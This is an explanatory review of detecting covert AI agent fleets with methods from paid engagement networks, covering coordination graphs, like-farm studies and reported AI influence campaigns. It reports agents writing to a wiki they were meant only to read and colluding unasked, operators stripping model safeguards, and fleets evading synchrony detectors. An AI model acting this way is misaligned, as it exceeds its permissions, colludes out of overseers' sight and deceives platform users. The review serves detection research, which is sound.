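# Detecting covert AI agent fleets with methods built for paid engagement networks

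## Paid engagement, coordinated accounts and AI agent fleets

A paid engagement network, which researchers call a blackmarket service, lets people buy or trade follows, likes, reposts or views on social media. Premium services charge money, while freemium services use credits that members earn by engaging with other members' posts. Researchers have been building detectors for the participating accounts for more than a decade, and many of these detectors look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence.

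Platforms now face a related problem from fleets of AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose and carry out actions, such as posting and replying, with little human help. An agent fleet is a group of accounts that AI agents run for a shared goal while posing as independent users. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets the goal and supplies the accounts. How well the older detectors work on such fleets depends on what the two kinds of network have in common.

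If 200 accounts praise the same blender in one week, a platform has to decide what to do about them. The accounts may belong to customers of an engagement service, real people who promote a stranger's product so that strangers will promote their own posts. One operator may be running all 200 with AI agents, or they may belong to people who simply like the blender. The posts could look much the same in all three cases. Deleting the accounts would silence 200 people who did nothing wrong if they are fans, but nobody if they are an AI fleet.

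### Bots, sockpuppets and collusive accounts

In the loosest sense, a bot is an account run by software, but definitions vary. *Social Bots* (2017) includes accounts that a human partly controls, whereas *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) reserves "social bot" for automated accounts and uses "sockpuppet" for accounts that a person operates manually. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) defines a sockpuppet by ownership, as any account whose owner, the puppetmaster, controls at least one other account. The ownership definition is more useful here because it allows an AI persona to be both a bot and a sockpuppet.

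Account ownership is also hard to see from outside. Kumar and colleagues had private data from Disqus, a company that hosts comment sections, on 2.9 million users in nine communities. They labelled two accounts as sockpuppets if both had posted from the same internet address within 15 minutes of each other in at least three discussions. They found 3,656 sockpuppets this way. Not all were malicious, and some puppetmasters made little effort to hide that their accounts belonged together.

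A collusive account usually belongs to a real person who gives or receives engagement through a blackmarket service alongside ordinary use. *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media*, a survey by Dutta and Chakraborty (2020), contrasts these accounts with bots and sockpuppets. Collusive accounts act at different times, so they lack the synchrony of bots, where several accounts act within the same short time window. Each is also controlled by its real owner, rather than by one puppetmaster as sockpuppets are. According to the survey, collusive users are hard to catch with tools for finding fake accounts because they mix genuine activity with the traded kind, and hard to catch with tools for finding bots because they are human.

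An agent fleet combines features of two categories in this table. Like a sockpuppet group, it has a single controller, but its accounts can show the ordinary-looking mix of activity that marks a collusive account. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They expect such agents to evade detectors that look for synchrony by varying their posting rhythms. The survey's row on bots, written in 2020, does not fit these accounts.

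The likeness to collusive accounts is also limited. A collusive user is a real person with ordinary activity, interests and acquaintances, all of which a fleet has to fabricate. Dutta and Chakraborty also describe collusion as self-focused, since the user wants more visibility for their own content, and they contrast it with fake accounts that exist to promote someone else's. A fleet resembles the fake accounts in this respect, because its personas' reputations matter only as a means to the operator's end.

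The broadest term is coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while misleading others about who they are or about the fact that they are connected. Facebook introduced the term in July 2018, according to *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024). Behaviour can be coordinated or inauthentic without being both. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) gives the examples of activists, who are coordinated but authentic, and a lone fake account, which is inauthentic but not coordinated.

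The term doesn't fit paid engagement well. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now reserves it in its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy for sophisticated operations in which "false identities are central". A directed agent fleet clearly qualifies. A real person who trades likes under their own name deceives people about why they liked something, rather than about who they are.

How tightly a group coordinates also doesn't show whether it means harm. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) compared communities by how tightly they coordinated. One harmless community was so tightly coordinated that earlier methods would have flagged it as malicious, and the blender's fans could easily resemble it. Another community had the second-lowest coordination, yet the more coordinated its members were, the more propaganda they spread.

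### Who directs the agents

Even if the platform establishes that AI agents run all 200 accounts, it does not know whether it has found a fleet. One operator may direct all the agents, separate owners may have given their agents the same goal, or the agents may have begun to cooperate without anyone telling them to.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about fleets directed by one operator, and think a single adversary could run thousands of personas. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for agents secretly run by the same operator on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Its signals were identical posts under different names, activity in the same ten-minute windows, names that differ only by a number, and agents that comment on their own posts. Of 27,270 agents, 3,734 (13.7%) showed at least one signal, but only 20 showed three or more. The larger figure probably overstates the number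 of fleet members, because it includes 1,183 agents that commented on their own posts, which an agent can do without being part of a fleet.

The biggest operation in that study shows how hard it is to tell one operator from many owners. Agents using 136 names posted the same short command 2,411 times to mint a digital token called CLAW. One person could have arranged this, or 136 people could each have sent an agent to collect the token, since the command presumably reads the same whoever posts it.

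A simulation suggests that agents with only a goal in common leave traces much like those of an organised team. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 10 campaign agents among 40 agents that played ordinary users. The campaigners had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In the first setting they knew only this goal, in the second they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third they also conferred every five rounds and adopted a joint strategy. When they knew only the goal, 74% of the possible links between campaigners existed, compared with 89% in both other settings. Similarity in what pairs of campaigners reposted rose from 0.28 to 0.31 to 0.35 across the three settings, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary users.

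Most of the gap between campaigners and ordinary users existed before the campaigners knew of each other. A detector based on overlapping reposts would therefore have trouble distinguishing a team from uncoordinated accounts with the same aim. The simulation may overstate this problem because all ten agents had the same basic instructions and a hashtag that nobody else knew at the start. Agents with separate owners would probably differ more.

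AI agents have also cooperated without being instructed to. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had a task that required looking things up on the web. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, but they found a way to write on an obscure German wiki and used it to ask each other for answers and pool what they had. According to Fortune (2026), the episode lasted roughly two months and involved more than 15,000 edits. An outsider who looked only at the traces would have found many accounts with a common origin working together, even though nobody had set up a covert fleet. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that an independent researcher found more such sites by searching for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused.

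Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* surveys a similar tendency among trading agents, which drift towards collusion although nobody programs them to collude. Such cases are hard to fit under a policy like Meta's, which covers networks that the same people control "with the goal of deceiving", because those people may control the agents without having that goal. Schroeder and colleagues point out that even within one fleet, if agents adapt locally and check in with a central node only now and then, it becomes unclear how much of their behaviour anyone ordered.

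### Graphs and error rates

Most of the evidence in such cases comes from two kinds of network. An engagement graph links accounts to the posts, pages or accounts they engage with. A coordination graph links two accounts to each other when they behave alike more often than expected. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes how to turn an engagement graph into a coordination graph. The investigator first guesses what suspicious accounts would have in common, such as links, images or posting times, then connects each account to the items it used, and finally connects pairs of accounts according to how much their items overlap.

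In the example below, agents in a fleet run accounts A, B and C. The other three accounts are organic, meaning that they belong to no network or fleet. Account D belongs to a fan of the blender. The last column is the detector's score, which is the largest number of liked posts that the account shares with any one other account.

| Account | Who runs it | Posts it liked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
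| A | Fleet | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| B | Fleet | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| C | Fleet | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 |
| D | Organic (fan) | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| E | Organic | 4, 7 | 1 |
| F | Organic | 8 | 0 |

The middle columns show the engagement graph as a list. If the investigator links accounts that share at least three posts, the coordination graph has three links, A–B, A–D and B–D, and the detector flags A, B and D. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the fleet, is two out of three, or 67%. The false positive rate, the share of organic accounts that the detector flags, is one out of three, or 33%. Recall, the share of the fleet that the detector flags, is also 67%, because it missed C.

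AUC measures how well a detector ranks accounts, regardless of the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fleet account scores higher than a randomly chosen organic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Three fleet accounts and three organic ones make nine pairs. The fleet account scores higher in every pair except C and D, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A detector with a good AUC can therefore still flag a fan's account at a particular cut-off. The harm from a given false positive rate also depends on how rare fleets are among all accounts.

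Applying the words "more often than expected" in the definition of a coordination graph requires a null model, a description of what the data would look like without coordination. Four of the six accounts liked post 1, so a shared like on that post is weak evidence of coordination. Pacheco and colleagues give popular items less weight for this reason. When links remain noisy, they keep only the strongest, which raises precision but lowers recall.

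Without such care, a coordination graph can quickly fill with links. In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) linked Moltbook agents that had joined the same burst of activity. By default, a burst meant at least five agents engaging with one item within ten minutes. The average agent in the graph had about 50 links, and 97% of the agents formed a single connected piece. A link in that graph is only a reason to look further, and Mukherjee and colleagues note that fan communities can look the same.

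Published scores also depend on how researchers labeled the accounts. Kumar and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 for telling pairs of sockpuppets from pairs of ordinary users, but 0.68 for telling whether a single account is a sockpuppet. The gap is a good reason to study accounts together, but part of it may come from the labels, because two accounts had to post close together in the same discussions to count as sockpuppets.

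*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports a precision of 94%, based on a manual check of 200 flagged accounts on a platform for AI agents. The detector flagged 115,232 of 174,458 agents, so even at 94% precision, roughly 7,000 of the flags would be wrong. Of the flagged agents, 98,504 tested positive for posting several times less than a second apart, which is strong evidence of automation but, on a platform full of AI agents, much weaker evidence that two accounts are connected.

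### Three senses of transfer

People who say a method for paid engagement networks "transfers" to agent fleets may be referring to a signal, a trained model or a way of reasoning.

A signal transfers if the same measurement still separates coordinated accounts from organic ones, even if the cut-off has to change. The choice of cut-off can greatly affect how common synchrony among AI agents appears to be. *Topological collapse* counted synchrony only when more than ten agents posted to one thread within five seconds, and identified 27 agents. Mukherjee and colleagues used a cut-off of five agents within ten minutes, and found 5,479 bursts around posts in 30 days of Moltbook data.

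A trained model transfers only if it works on the new accounts with the weights it learned from the old ones. This is much harder, and there are signs that models struggle with it even when the adversary stays the same. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), a classifier's precision fell sharply on one task because it misclassified the coordination of legitimate communities as a campaign. It had not learned patterns of legitimate coordination that generalized to unseen activity, and it also raised false alarms when many people reacted to the same real-world event. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that testing on a random sample of the same data overstates a model's performance, and that a model that does well on such a test can fail as a platform changes. A model trained on collusive accounts would face a bigger change when applied to AI agents,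 because collusive accounts belong to people with real histories, while the agents' personas have invented ones.

Of the three, the reasoning is the easiest to transfer. Pacheco and colleagues assume that authentic users act somewhat independently, and treat "a surprising lack of independence" as evidence of coordination. This argument does not depend on the activity being likes or the users being human. It does require a sound estimate of how similar independent accounts normally are, and AI agents complicate that estimate. Two strangers whose agents run on the same language model may get similar posts without any contact. Agents that interact can become even more similar. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites experiments in which interacting agents spontaneously developed shared conventions and biases. A null model for agent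 fleets would have to be based on unconnected AI agents, since one based on human users would make almost any two agents look suspicious.

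## How paid engagement networks operate

A blender maker can get a thousand likes from either a premium or a freemium service. The likes look the same on the post, but they come from different kinds of accounts, and a detector that finds one kind may miss the other.

### A premium order

For *The Many Faces of Link Fraud* (2017), Shah, Lamba and colleagues found sellers by searching Google for phrases such as "buy Twitter followers". Premium sellers offered packages of 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 followers and asked only for a username and payment. They did not need the customer's password because anyone can follow a public account.

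Dutta and Chakraborty describe services that let customers choose the quantity of engagement, the location of the accounts, the time of delivery and a field such as fashion or music. "Auto" packages spread the engagement out, for example by delivering 100 retweets over two to four days. Sellers also promise privacy, refunds and retention (engagement that stays in place), and some replace whatever disappears. Other products include GitHub stars, SoundCloud plays and verification badges, though badge sellers want customers who already have a Wikipedia page or news coverage.

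Some sellers deliver likes in a burst and others gradually. For *Paying for Likes?* (2014), De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues ordered likes from four like farms, which sell likes on Facebook pages. AuthenticLikes supplied more than 700 likes within four hours and then stopped. BoostLikes spread its 621 likes over about two weeks, in a pattern much like that of an ordinary Facebook advertisement. It also charged the most, $190 for 1,000 American likes, so customers may be paying extra for a discreet pace or for better accounts.

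Customers seldom get exactly what they order. Shah and colleagues ordered followers in batches of 1,000 from four premium sellers and received between 1,060 and 1,361 per order, while the buyers in *What They Do in Shadows* (2014) received as few as 738. In *Detecting and Reasoning Collusive Activities in Online Media*, Dutta (2021) posted tweets from decoy accounts, which exist only to attract traded engagement, then ordered 100 retweets from each of four premium services and received between 28 and 320. De Cristofaro and colleagues placed eight orders, and two never arrived even though they had paid in advance.

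### A freemium exchange

*Retweet Us, We Will Retweet You* (Dutta, Chetan and colleagues, 2018) describes how a credit-based freemium service works on Twitter. A member submits a tweet and decides how many credits to offer for a retweet. Other members see the tweet on the service's website. When one of them retweets it, the service transfers the credits from the author to the retweeter.

A member who has 20 credits and offers five for each retweet runs out after four retweets. To get more credits, the member has to retweet other people's tweets or pay for a subscription. The decoy tweets that Dutta submitted to four freemium services gained retweets in steps, probably because the credits kept running out, whereas retweets from premium services accumulated steadily. Freemium members were also most active outside office hours, which is consistent with people doing this work in their free time.

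Instead of using credits, some freemium services ask members to act on another platform, for instance by sharing a Facebook page in return for retweets. Others ask for an access token, a digital key that lets an outside application act through an account without its password. In return, a member can request perhaps 10 to 50 retweets within ten minutes, according to Dutta and Chakraborty. *Followers or Phantoms?* (2014) puts the reward for authorising one of these applications at about 60 to 100 followers.

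In exchange, the service gets to use the member's account. Freemium services also sell packages, and Shah and colleagues conclude that they use their members' accounts to fill the paid orders. A person who wanted 60 free followers can therefore end up following the blender company without choosing to.

How long purchased engagement lasts is a poor indicator of whether it came from a premium or freemium service. Shah and colleagues bought followers from four premium services and from the paid side of four freemium ones. About 3% of the premium followers later disappeared, compared with 32% of the freemium followers. Dutta found the opposite with retweets, losing 62% of those from premium services and 12% of those from freemium services. The two tests involved different kinds of engagement, and a single seller accounted for 222 of the 295 premium retweets that Dutta lost. Dutta speculates that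 premium retweeters delete their retweets to avoid detection, or that the sellers want customers to buy again.

### Whose accounts supply the engagement

Premium sellers have no members to draw on, so Shah and colleagues argue that they have to create fake accounts. A seller can use the same accounts for several brands. In the like-farm study, 213 accounts liked pages for both AuthenticLikes and MammothSocials, which suggests that one operator ran both brands. The accounts a seller controls also limit what it can deliver. Most of SocialFormula's likes came from profiles in Turkey, even when the buyer ordered likes from the United States.

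Real accounts can take part without their owners' consent. De Cristofaro and colleagues mention malware and malicious browser extensions as possible sources of fake likes. Consent is less clear with token sharing, because the owner agreed to give an application access but may not know how it uses that access. Researchers have not settled on how to regard such people. Dutta describes freemium retweeters as customers in one place and as victims whose accounts the service had compromised in another. The difference hardly shows in the data, but it matters to a platform deciding whether to suspend someone.

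Members of credit-based services are more clearly willing, since they choose which posts to engage with and collect the credits. Reciprocal groups, such as Instagram pods, can operate without a service. Their members agree, usually in a group chat, to like and comment on each other's posts. Researchers can't buy engagement from a pod or consult a public list of its requests, so they would probably have to join it to identify its members.

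### Why collusive accounts are hard to find

Most collusive accounts seem to belong to real people, but some appear to be bots. In the 2018 study by Dutta and colleagues, three annotators labelled 743 customers of credit-based services, classing 86 as bots, 275 as promotional accounts and 382 as normal. Dutta later found a somewhat higher share of bots, 83 of 475 premium retweeters and 97 of 475 freemium ones. The "normal" category included every account that fitted neither of the others, so it may contain some well-made fakes.

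The real members of these networks are hard to detect. According to *The Follower Count Fallacy* (2018), freemium services control their customers' activity so that measures such as the ratio of followers to friends resemble those of a random Twitter user. A customer's new followers are often other customers with real accounts. An earlier detector checked when an account's followers had joined, because sellers of fake accounts tend to create them in bulk. It found only 22.3% of the freemium customers. Searching for advertisements would not have worked much better, because fewer than 30% of the customers posted any.

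Members' genuine activity also makes collusion harder to detect. If a member retweets ten recipes out of interest and three strangers' posts for credits, the account's public record doesn't show which retweets were for credits. Investigators can learn more by checking whether many other accounts retweeted the same strangers' posts, which is why several detectors of collusive accounts use graphs.

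At the time, Twitter gave some accounts a verified badge to mark them as authentic. Dutta found 13 verified accounts among the 475 freemium retweeters and none among the 475 premium ones. This fits the idea that freemium services draw on established accounts, although the numbers are small.

### Labels from decoys

To train or test a detector, researchers need accounts they know to be collusive. They can find some by buying engagement for a decoy and recording which accounts deliver it.

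De Cristofaro and colleagues created 13 empty Facebook pages called "Virtual Electricity" and stated in the description that the page was not real and that nobody should like it. They promoted five pages with Facebook's own advertisements, at up to $6 a day for 15 days. For the other eight, they ordered likes from four like farms, placing one order with each farm for likes from users worldwide and one for likes from American users. They checked for new likes every two hours and collected the public friend lists and liked pages of the accounts that liked the pages. The follow-up, *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), reports 6,222 likes in total, 4,453 of them from the farms.

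| Like farm | Order | Price for 1,000 likes | Likes delivered | Accounts closed a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoostLikes | Worldwide | $70.00 | 0 | – |
| BoostLikes | US | $190.00 | 621 | 1 |
| SocialFormula | Worldwide | $14.99 | 984 | 11 |
| SocialFormula | US | $69.99 | 738 | 9 |
| AuthenticLikes | Worldwide | $49.95 | 755 | 8 |
| AuthenticLikes | US | $59.95 | 1,038 | 36 |
| MammothSocials | Worldwide | $20.00 | 0 | – |
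| MammothSocials | US | $95.00 | 317 | 9 |

Researchers can't rely on a platform's suspensions alone for labels. A month after the campaigns, Facebook had closed fewer than 4% of the accounts behind each order (last column), including orders whose likes had arrived in an obvious burst.

Accounts from the BoostLikes farm had liked a median of 63 pages, compared with 34 in a random sample of Facebook users and between 1,200 and 1,800 for the other farms. Among the BoostLikes accounts with public friend lists, the median number of friends was 850. De Cristofaro and colleagues could not tell whether the accounts belonged to real users or were careful imitations. A decoy can show that an account supplied a like, but not who controls the account.

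The likes from advertisements were not a clean comparison group either. The advertisements brought 1,769 likes to pages that contained no request for likes, from accounts that had typically liked between 600 and 1,000 other pages. Some of these may have been fake accounts that click on advertisements to look normal, so a detector trained to treat them all as organic might learn to miss fake accounts.

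### Labels from request lists

Researchers can get labels more cheaply from credit-based services, which have to show members which posts to engage with. For the 2018 study, Dutta and colleagues joined four such services with dummy accounts, traded retweets for a month and recorded whose tweets the services listed. Nearly all the customers they found came from two services, YouLikeHits and Like4Like, and 76 customers used both.

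Dutta, Arora and Chakraborty (2021) collected requests from these two services on a larger scale for *ABOME*, a public dataset. They built it between March and June 2019 with scrapers, programs that copy information from web pages. For the historical part, they went through the web addresses on YouLikeHits in sequence and found requests, many of them years old. They then looked up each item on Twitter or YouTube.

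| Request on YouLikeHits | Found | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter retweets | 36,029 | 23,522 |
| Twitter followers | 23,152 | 18,368 |
| YouTube likes | 69,200 | 58,091 |
| YouTube comments | 30,131 | 25,106 |
| YouTube subscriptions | 11,282 | 7,847 |

Dutta, Arora and Chakraborty write that only "a very small fraction" of items were missing, but their counts show that 16% to 35% were. They don't establish how many of those items the platforms removed because of collusion. The follower requests included 114 verified accounts.

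The second part of ABOME tracks 2,350 Twitter users and 4,989 tweets from both services over time. Every eight hours, scrapers recorded new posts, new retweets, and changes in who followed whom, so researchers can see traded engagement as it arrives, which a single snapshot cannot show. To stay within Twitter's limits on data collection, the dataset excludes users with more than 50,000 followers or followees and includes only the latest 100 retweets of each tweet.

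Researchers can use a request list to identify people who want engagement, and a decoy to identify the accounts that supply it. On a credit-based service these are mostly the same people, but members with a paid subscription may supply very little. An account may also be on the list without its owner having joined. One account on ABOME's follower list had 83.28 million followers. It seems unlikely that its owner was trading follows for credits, so somebody else may have submitted the account.

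The choice of organic accounts can matter as much. The 2018 study compared its customers with 1,000 researchers in machine learning and related fields, who could reasonably be assumed to be honest. These researchers probably differ from small businesses and aspiring musicians in many ways unrelated to collusion. A detector could therefore score well by recognising academics, but wrongly flag ordinary people who promote their own work.

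### The market in 2025 and 2026

Much of the trade now goes through social media marketing panels, websites that sell engagement on many platforms in one place. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal Telegram channels, examined 680 posts from 68 channels that advertised engagement services. The channels promoted 4,051 websites, which together covered 51 platforms. To win customers' trust, 39 of the channels posted images as "proof" of earlier deliveries, and some ran giveaways that let people try the service for free.

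Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested ten engagement sellers between September and November 2025 for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga. They published 126 non-political posts on seven platforms and bought engagement for them. For a few hundred euros, they received 37,814 likes, 17,553 comments, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. They traced the engagement to 30,011 accounts. Views were especially cheap, and €10 was enough to buy 156,000 on X.

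Much of the purchased engagement was still in place after four weeks: 43% on X, 56% on YouTube, 79% on Facebook, 84% on Instagram and all of it on Bluesky. Removing the accounts does not necessarily remove the engagement they delivered. The Russian network VKontakte had removed 96% of the accounts after five weeks, yet 70% of the purchased engagement had still been there at four weeks.

Sellers delivered about 76.5% of the orders within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret slow delivery as a sign that platforms are catching more of the activity. Sellers may also be slowing delivery deliberately, as BoostLikes seems to have done in 2014. The test also used more sellers than before and added Bluesky, which could explain part of the drop.

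Sellers use the same accounts for very different customers. Besides the test posts, the accounts mostly promoted commercial material or cryptocurrency scams, but some also followed Indian politicians or spread praise of China's armed forces. An account that a platform finds through a purchased like may therefore be part of a political campaign, or may just belong to a seller with many kinds of customers.

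Payments give a rough idea of the sellers' size. The researchers paid in cryptocurrency, and analysts at Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit could link only four of the ten payments to a seller's own wallet. The wallet of a seller probably based in Russia had received about $265,000 in 681 payments since September 2023. Another seller's wallet had received about $124,000 in 1,307 payments. These are minimum figures, since a seller can easily open more wallets.

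A separate market supplies the sellers with the means to create accounts. Many platforms verify a phone number by text message before they accept a new user. SIM farms, which control large numbers of phone numbers, sell the ability to receive these messages. In December 2025 the University of Cambridge launched an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms.

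It remains unclear whether sellers now use AI to write the comments they supply. In the NATO centre's publication, Cyabra, a company that detects fake accounts, analyses influence operations and compares older bots with accounts from 2024 and 2025. It found that the newer accounts increasingly reply to journalists and influencers with short comments that suit the topic and tone of the post, and it attributes the change to generative AI. This analysis does not establish whether the comments a customer orders from a panel are also written by AI.

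Sellers could presumably use AI to write comments without much technical difficulty. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a similar system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote posts, other tools made the pictures and videos, and commercial software published everything without further human help. AI would be more useful for comments meant to persuade people than for much of what sellers offer, because likes, follows and views contain no text, and a customer who only wants a higher comment count may not care what the comments say.

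## How AI agent fleets operate

A paid engagement service can recruit real people, but the operator of an agent fleet starts with software and must give each account a personality, a past and a way to decide what to do next.

### The parts of an agent

Operators of covert fleets don't publish their designs, so the clearest descriptions come from simulations. In a simulation by Orlando and colleagues, each agent has a persona, a memory and an action policy, and receives a feed of other accounts' posts.

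The persona is a short description of the character that the agent plays. The operator of a blender fleet might write that one account belongs to Marta, a nurse who bakes at weekends. The program that runs the agent gives this text to the language model every time the model acts, so the character stays consistent.

An agent's memory stores what the agent has done and how others responded. A language model on its own retains nothing from one request to the next. Without a memory, an agent might claim on Monday to love its new blender and ask on Tuesday which blender to buy.

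An agent sees what is happening on the platform through its feed. In the simulation, each agent received up to 100 posts per round, half from accounts it followed and half from a random selection of other accounts.

The action policy determines whether the agent posts, comments, reposts, likes, follows someone or stays silent. A language model could make this choice from the persona, memory and feed. Orlando and colleagues chose actions partly by random number, and the model wrote any text an action needed.

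In a typical round, Marta's program might give the model her persona, her recent history and the latest posts. The model picks a stranger's question about soup and writes a reply that mentions the blender. The program publishes and stores the reply, and the model's input for the next round includes the reply's six likes. An older bot would have posted its advertisement on schedule, whether or not anyone had asked a relevant question.

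An agent also needs an account, and a single agent can run several. The operator can let agents open new accounts or buy existing ones. A platform sees only the accounts, so even a complete list of a fleet's accounts would not show how many agents ran them.

### Working towards a shared goal

The simplest way for an operator to turn separate agents into a fleet is to put the same goal in all their instructions. The operator can also tell them which accounts are on their side, or give them a channel for planning together.

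Orlando and colleagues built such a channel for one version of their simulation. Every five rounds, the campaign agents received summaries of their recent posts and the engagement they received, and each agent proposed three recommendations. A separate orchestrator agent grouped the proposals by theme, counted how often each theme appeared and sent the five leading strategies back to all the campaign agents.

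Agents can also share a plan without exchanging messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations run by people using Claude, the company's AI model. The operations kept their doctrine in files and reused it almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Other shared files listed approved sources. The people who produced the content did not need to coordinate with each other, or even know each other, because they worked from the same files. Agents could do the same. An investigator who looked for messages between their accounts would find none, and would have to infer the connection from what the accounts did.

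Schroeder and colleagues call a group of agents a malicious AI swarm only if it has all the features they list, including lasting memories, varied content and real-time adaptation. This definition is stricter than that of an agent fleet, so 200 agents that had the same instructions and never changed their behaviour would be a fleet but not a swarm. Schroeder and colleagues contrast swarms with older coordinated campaigns, in which people scheduled posts by hand, followed rigid scripts and repeated content to make it look popular to ranking algorithms.

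Some of the abilities they attribute to swarms are forecasts. They expect agents to map a platform's communities, tailor messages to each, and stay active in a community long enough to shift how its members talk. They also expect swarms to run very large numbers of small experiments. If Marta's replies about soup got more likes than her product reviews, then within an hour the other personas could switch to replying. This might help the campaign, but many supposedly unrelated people would change their habits at the same time.

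### The fox8 botnet

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. Yang and Menczer named the network fox8 after a website that the accounts promoted.

Yang and Menczer found the network because ChatGPT sometimes refused a request and the software published the refusal as an ordinary post, including the phrase "as an AI language model". A simple filter could prevent this, so searching for refusals finds only careless operators. Yang and Menczer also tried existing tools for detecting bots and AI-written text, but these could not reliably distinguish the accounts from human users.

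### Campaigns in which agents ran the accounts

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, September 2026) describes operations that come much closer to the definition of a fleet. According to US officials and security researchers, operators in Iran, China and Israel downloaded Chinese AI models and used them to build agents. Hundreds of agents then opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The officials said this was one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening the accounts to coordinating their messages.

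In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. They could do this because anyone can download and modify these models. They could also run the models on their own computers, where no AI company could shut them down.

The campaigns were crude, according to a longer reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). US intelligence agencies, technology companies and security experts noticed them and concluded that governments had backed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns and that private companies had run two Israeli ones. Crude campaigns are easier to catch, so they are probably over-represented among the known cases.

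In the first half of 2026, the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They tagged journalists and politicians in comments that spread popular memes and criticism of the Republican Party. The accounts had nearly 80,000 followers, but this number is hard to interpret because an operator can buy followers or have the fleet's accounts follow each other.

Meta may have found part of the same campaign. Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026), a Greek news report from August, describes dozens of Iranian accounts on Facebook and Instagram that posed as Americans and used AI to produce political content and memes. Meta called the wider trend "technically significant" and wrote that AI was now part of automated systems that can produce, adapt and distribute content with little human involvement.

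Sources give more detail about one of the Israeli campaigns, but they disagree. A US security official said that agents belonging to IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, had created thousands of accounts on four platforms. The accounts commented on the coming Israeli election, with posts both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of *NYT* reporting, IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, but that only about 1,000 worked. He said that the agents were not very successful at increasing engagement, and that the company was doing defensive research on how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

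Whether IntelEye created or bought its accounts matters for detection. Accounts that agents open for a campaign have no history and may share a creation date. Accounts from a seller may be years old and may have supplied engagement to other customers. A detector that looks for bulk registration might therefore find the fleet if IntelEye created the accounts, as in the official's version, but miss it if IntelEye bought them, as in Sellek's.

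Posting on both sides also makes detection harder. Investigators often look for accounts that push the same opinion, but IntelEye's accounts would have been split between two opposing sides. They would still have shared a topic and an operator. If Sellek is right that the purpose was research, the company may not have cared which side benefited.

### Campaigns in which AI had other jobs

News reports often describe a campaign as AI-driven when a model did only part of the work, such as writing the posts, the software that publishes them, or staff reports to their boss. Such a campaign can leave very different traces from one in which agents choose what each account does.

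One operation in Anthropic's report combined a fake network with something like a paid engagement service. Anthropic links it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to a platform for influencing Malaysian politics. The platform managed more than 1,000 fake X accounts and let its user set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account.

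The platform also kept each account looking ordinary for a period before using it. An ordinary early history is therefore weak evidence that an account belongs to a real person. According to Anthropic, the operators used Claude to build and run the network. It remains unclear whether a model chose what each account did or wrote conventional software to do so.

Anthropic traced another operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network consisted of about 70 fabricated news websites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 X accounts that posted comments. Claude wrote articles for the sites and rewrote real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists.

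Familiar signals helped expose this network, even though AI had written the text. On 11 September 2025, its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone varied by region. Most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025, and the operators had registered the websites within ten weeks and hosted them together. A fleet with a varied writing style can still be detected if its operator sets everything up in one batch.

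The role of AI is less clear for the bot accounts that X reported in August 2026. X claimed to have found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which posted about data centres. Simple scripts can also run bots, so these numbers don't show how many of the accounts used AI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts of Chinese origin that also posted about data centres, but it is unclear whether they overlap with those X found.

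The people behind the accounts in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT to write posts and code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also used it to extract usernames and format data for worksheets, which suggests that people were tracking the accounts by hand. ChatGPT helped them automate some of the work, but a login script does not process a feed or select which users to answer.

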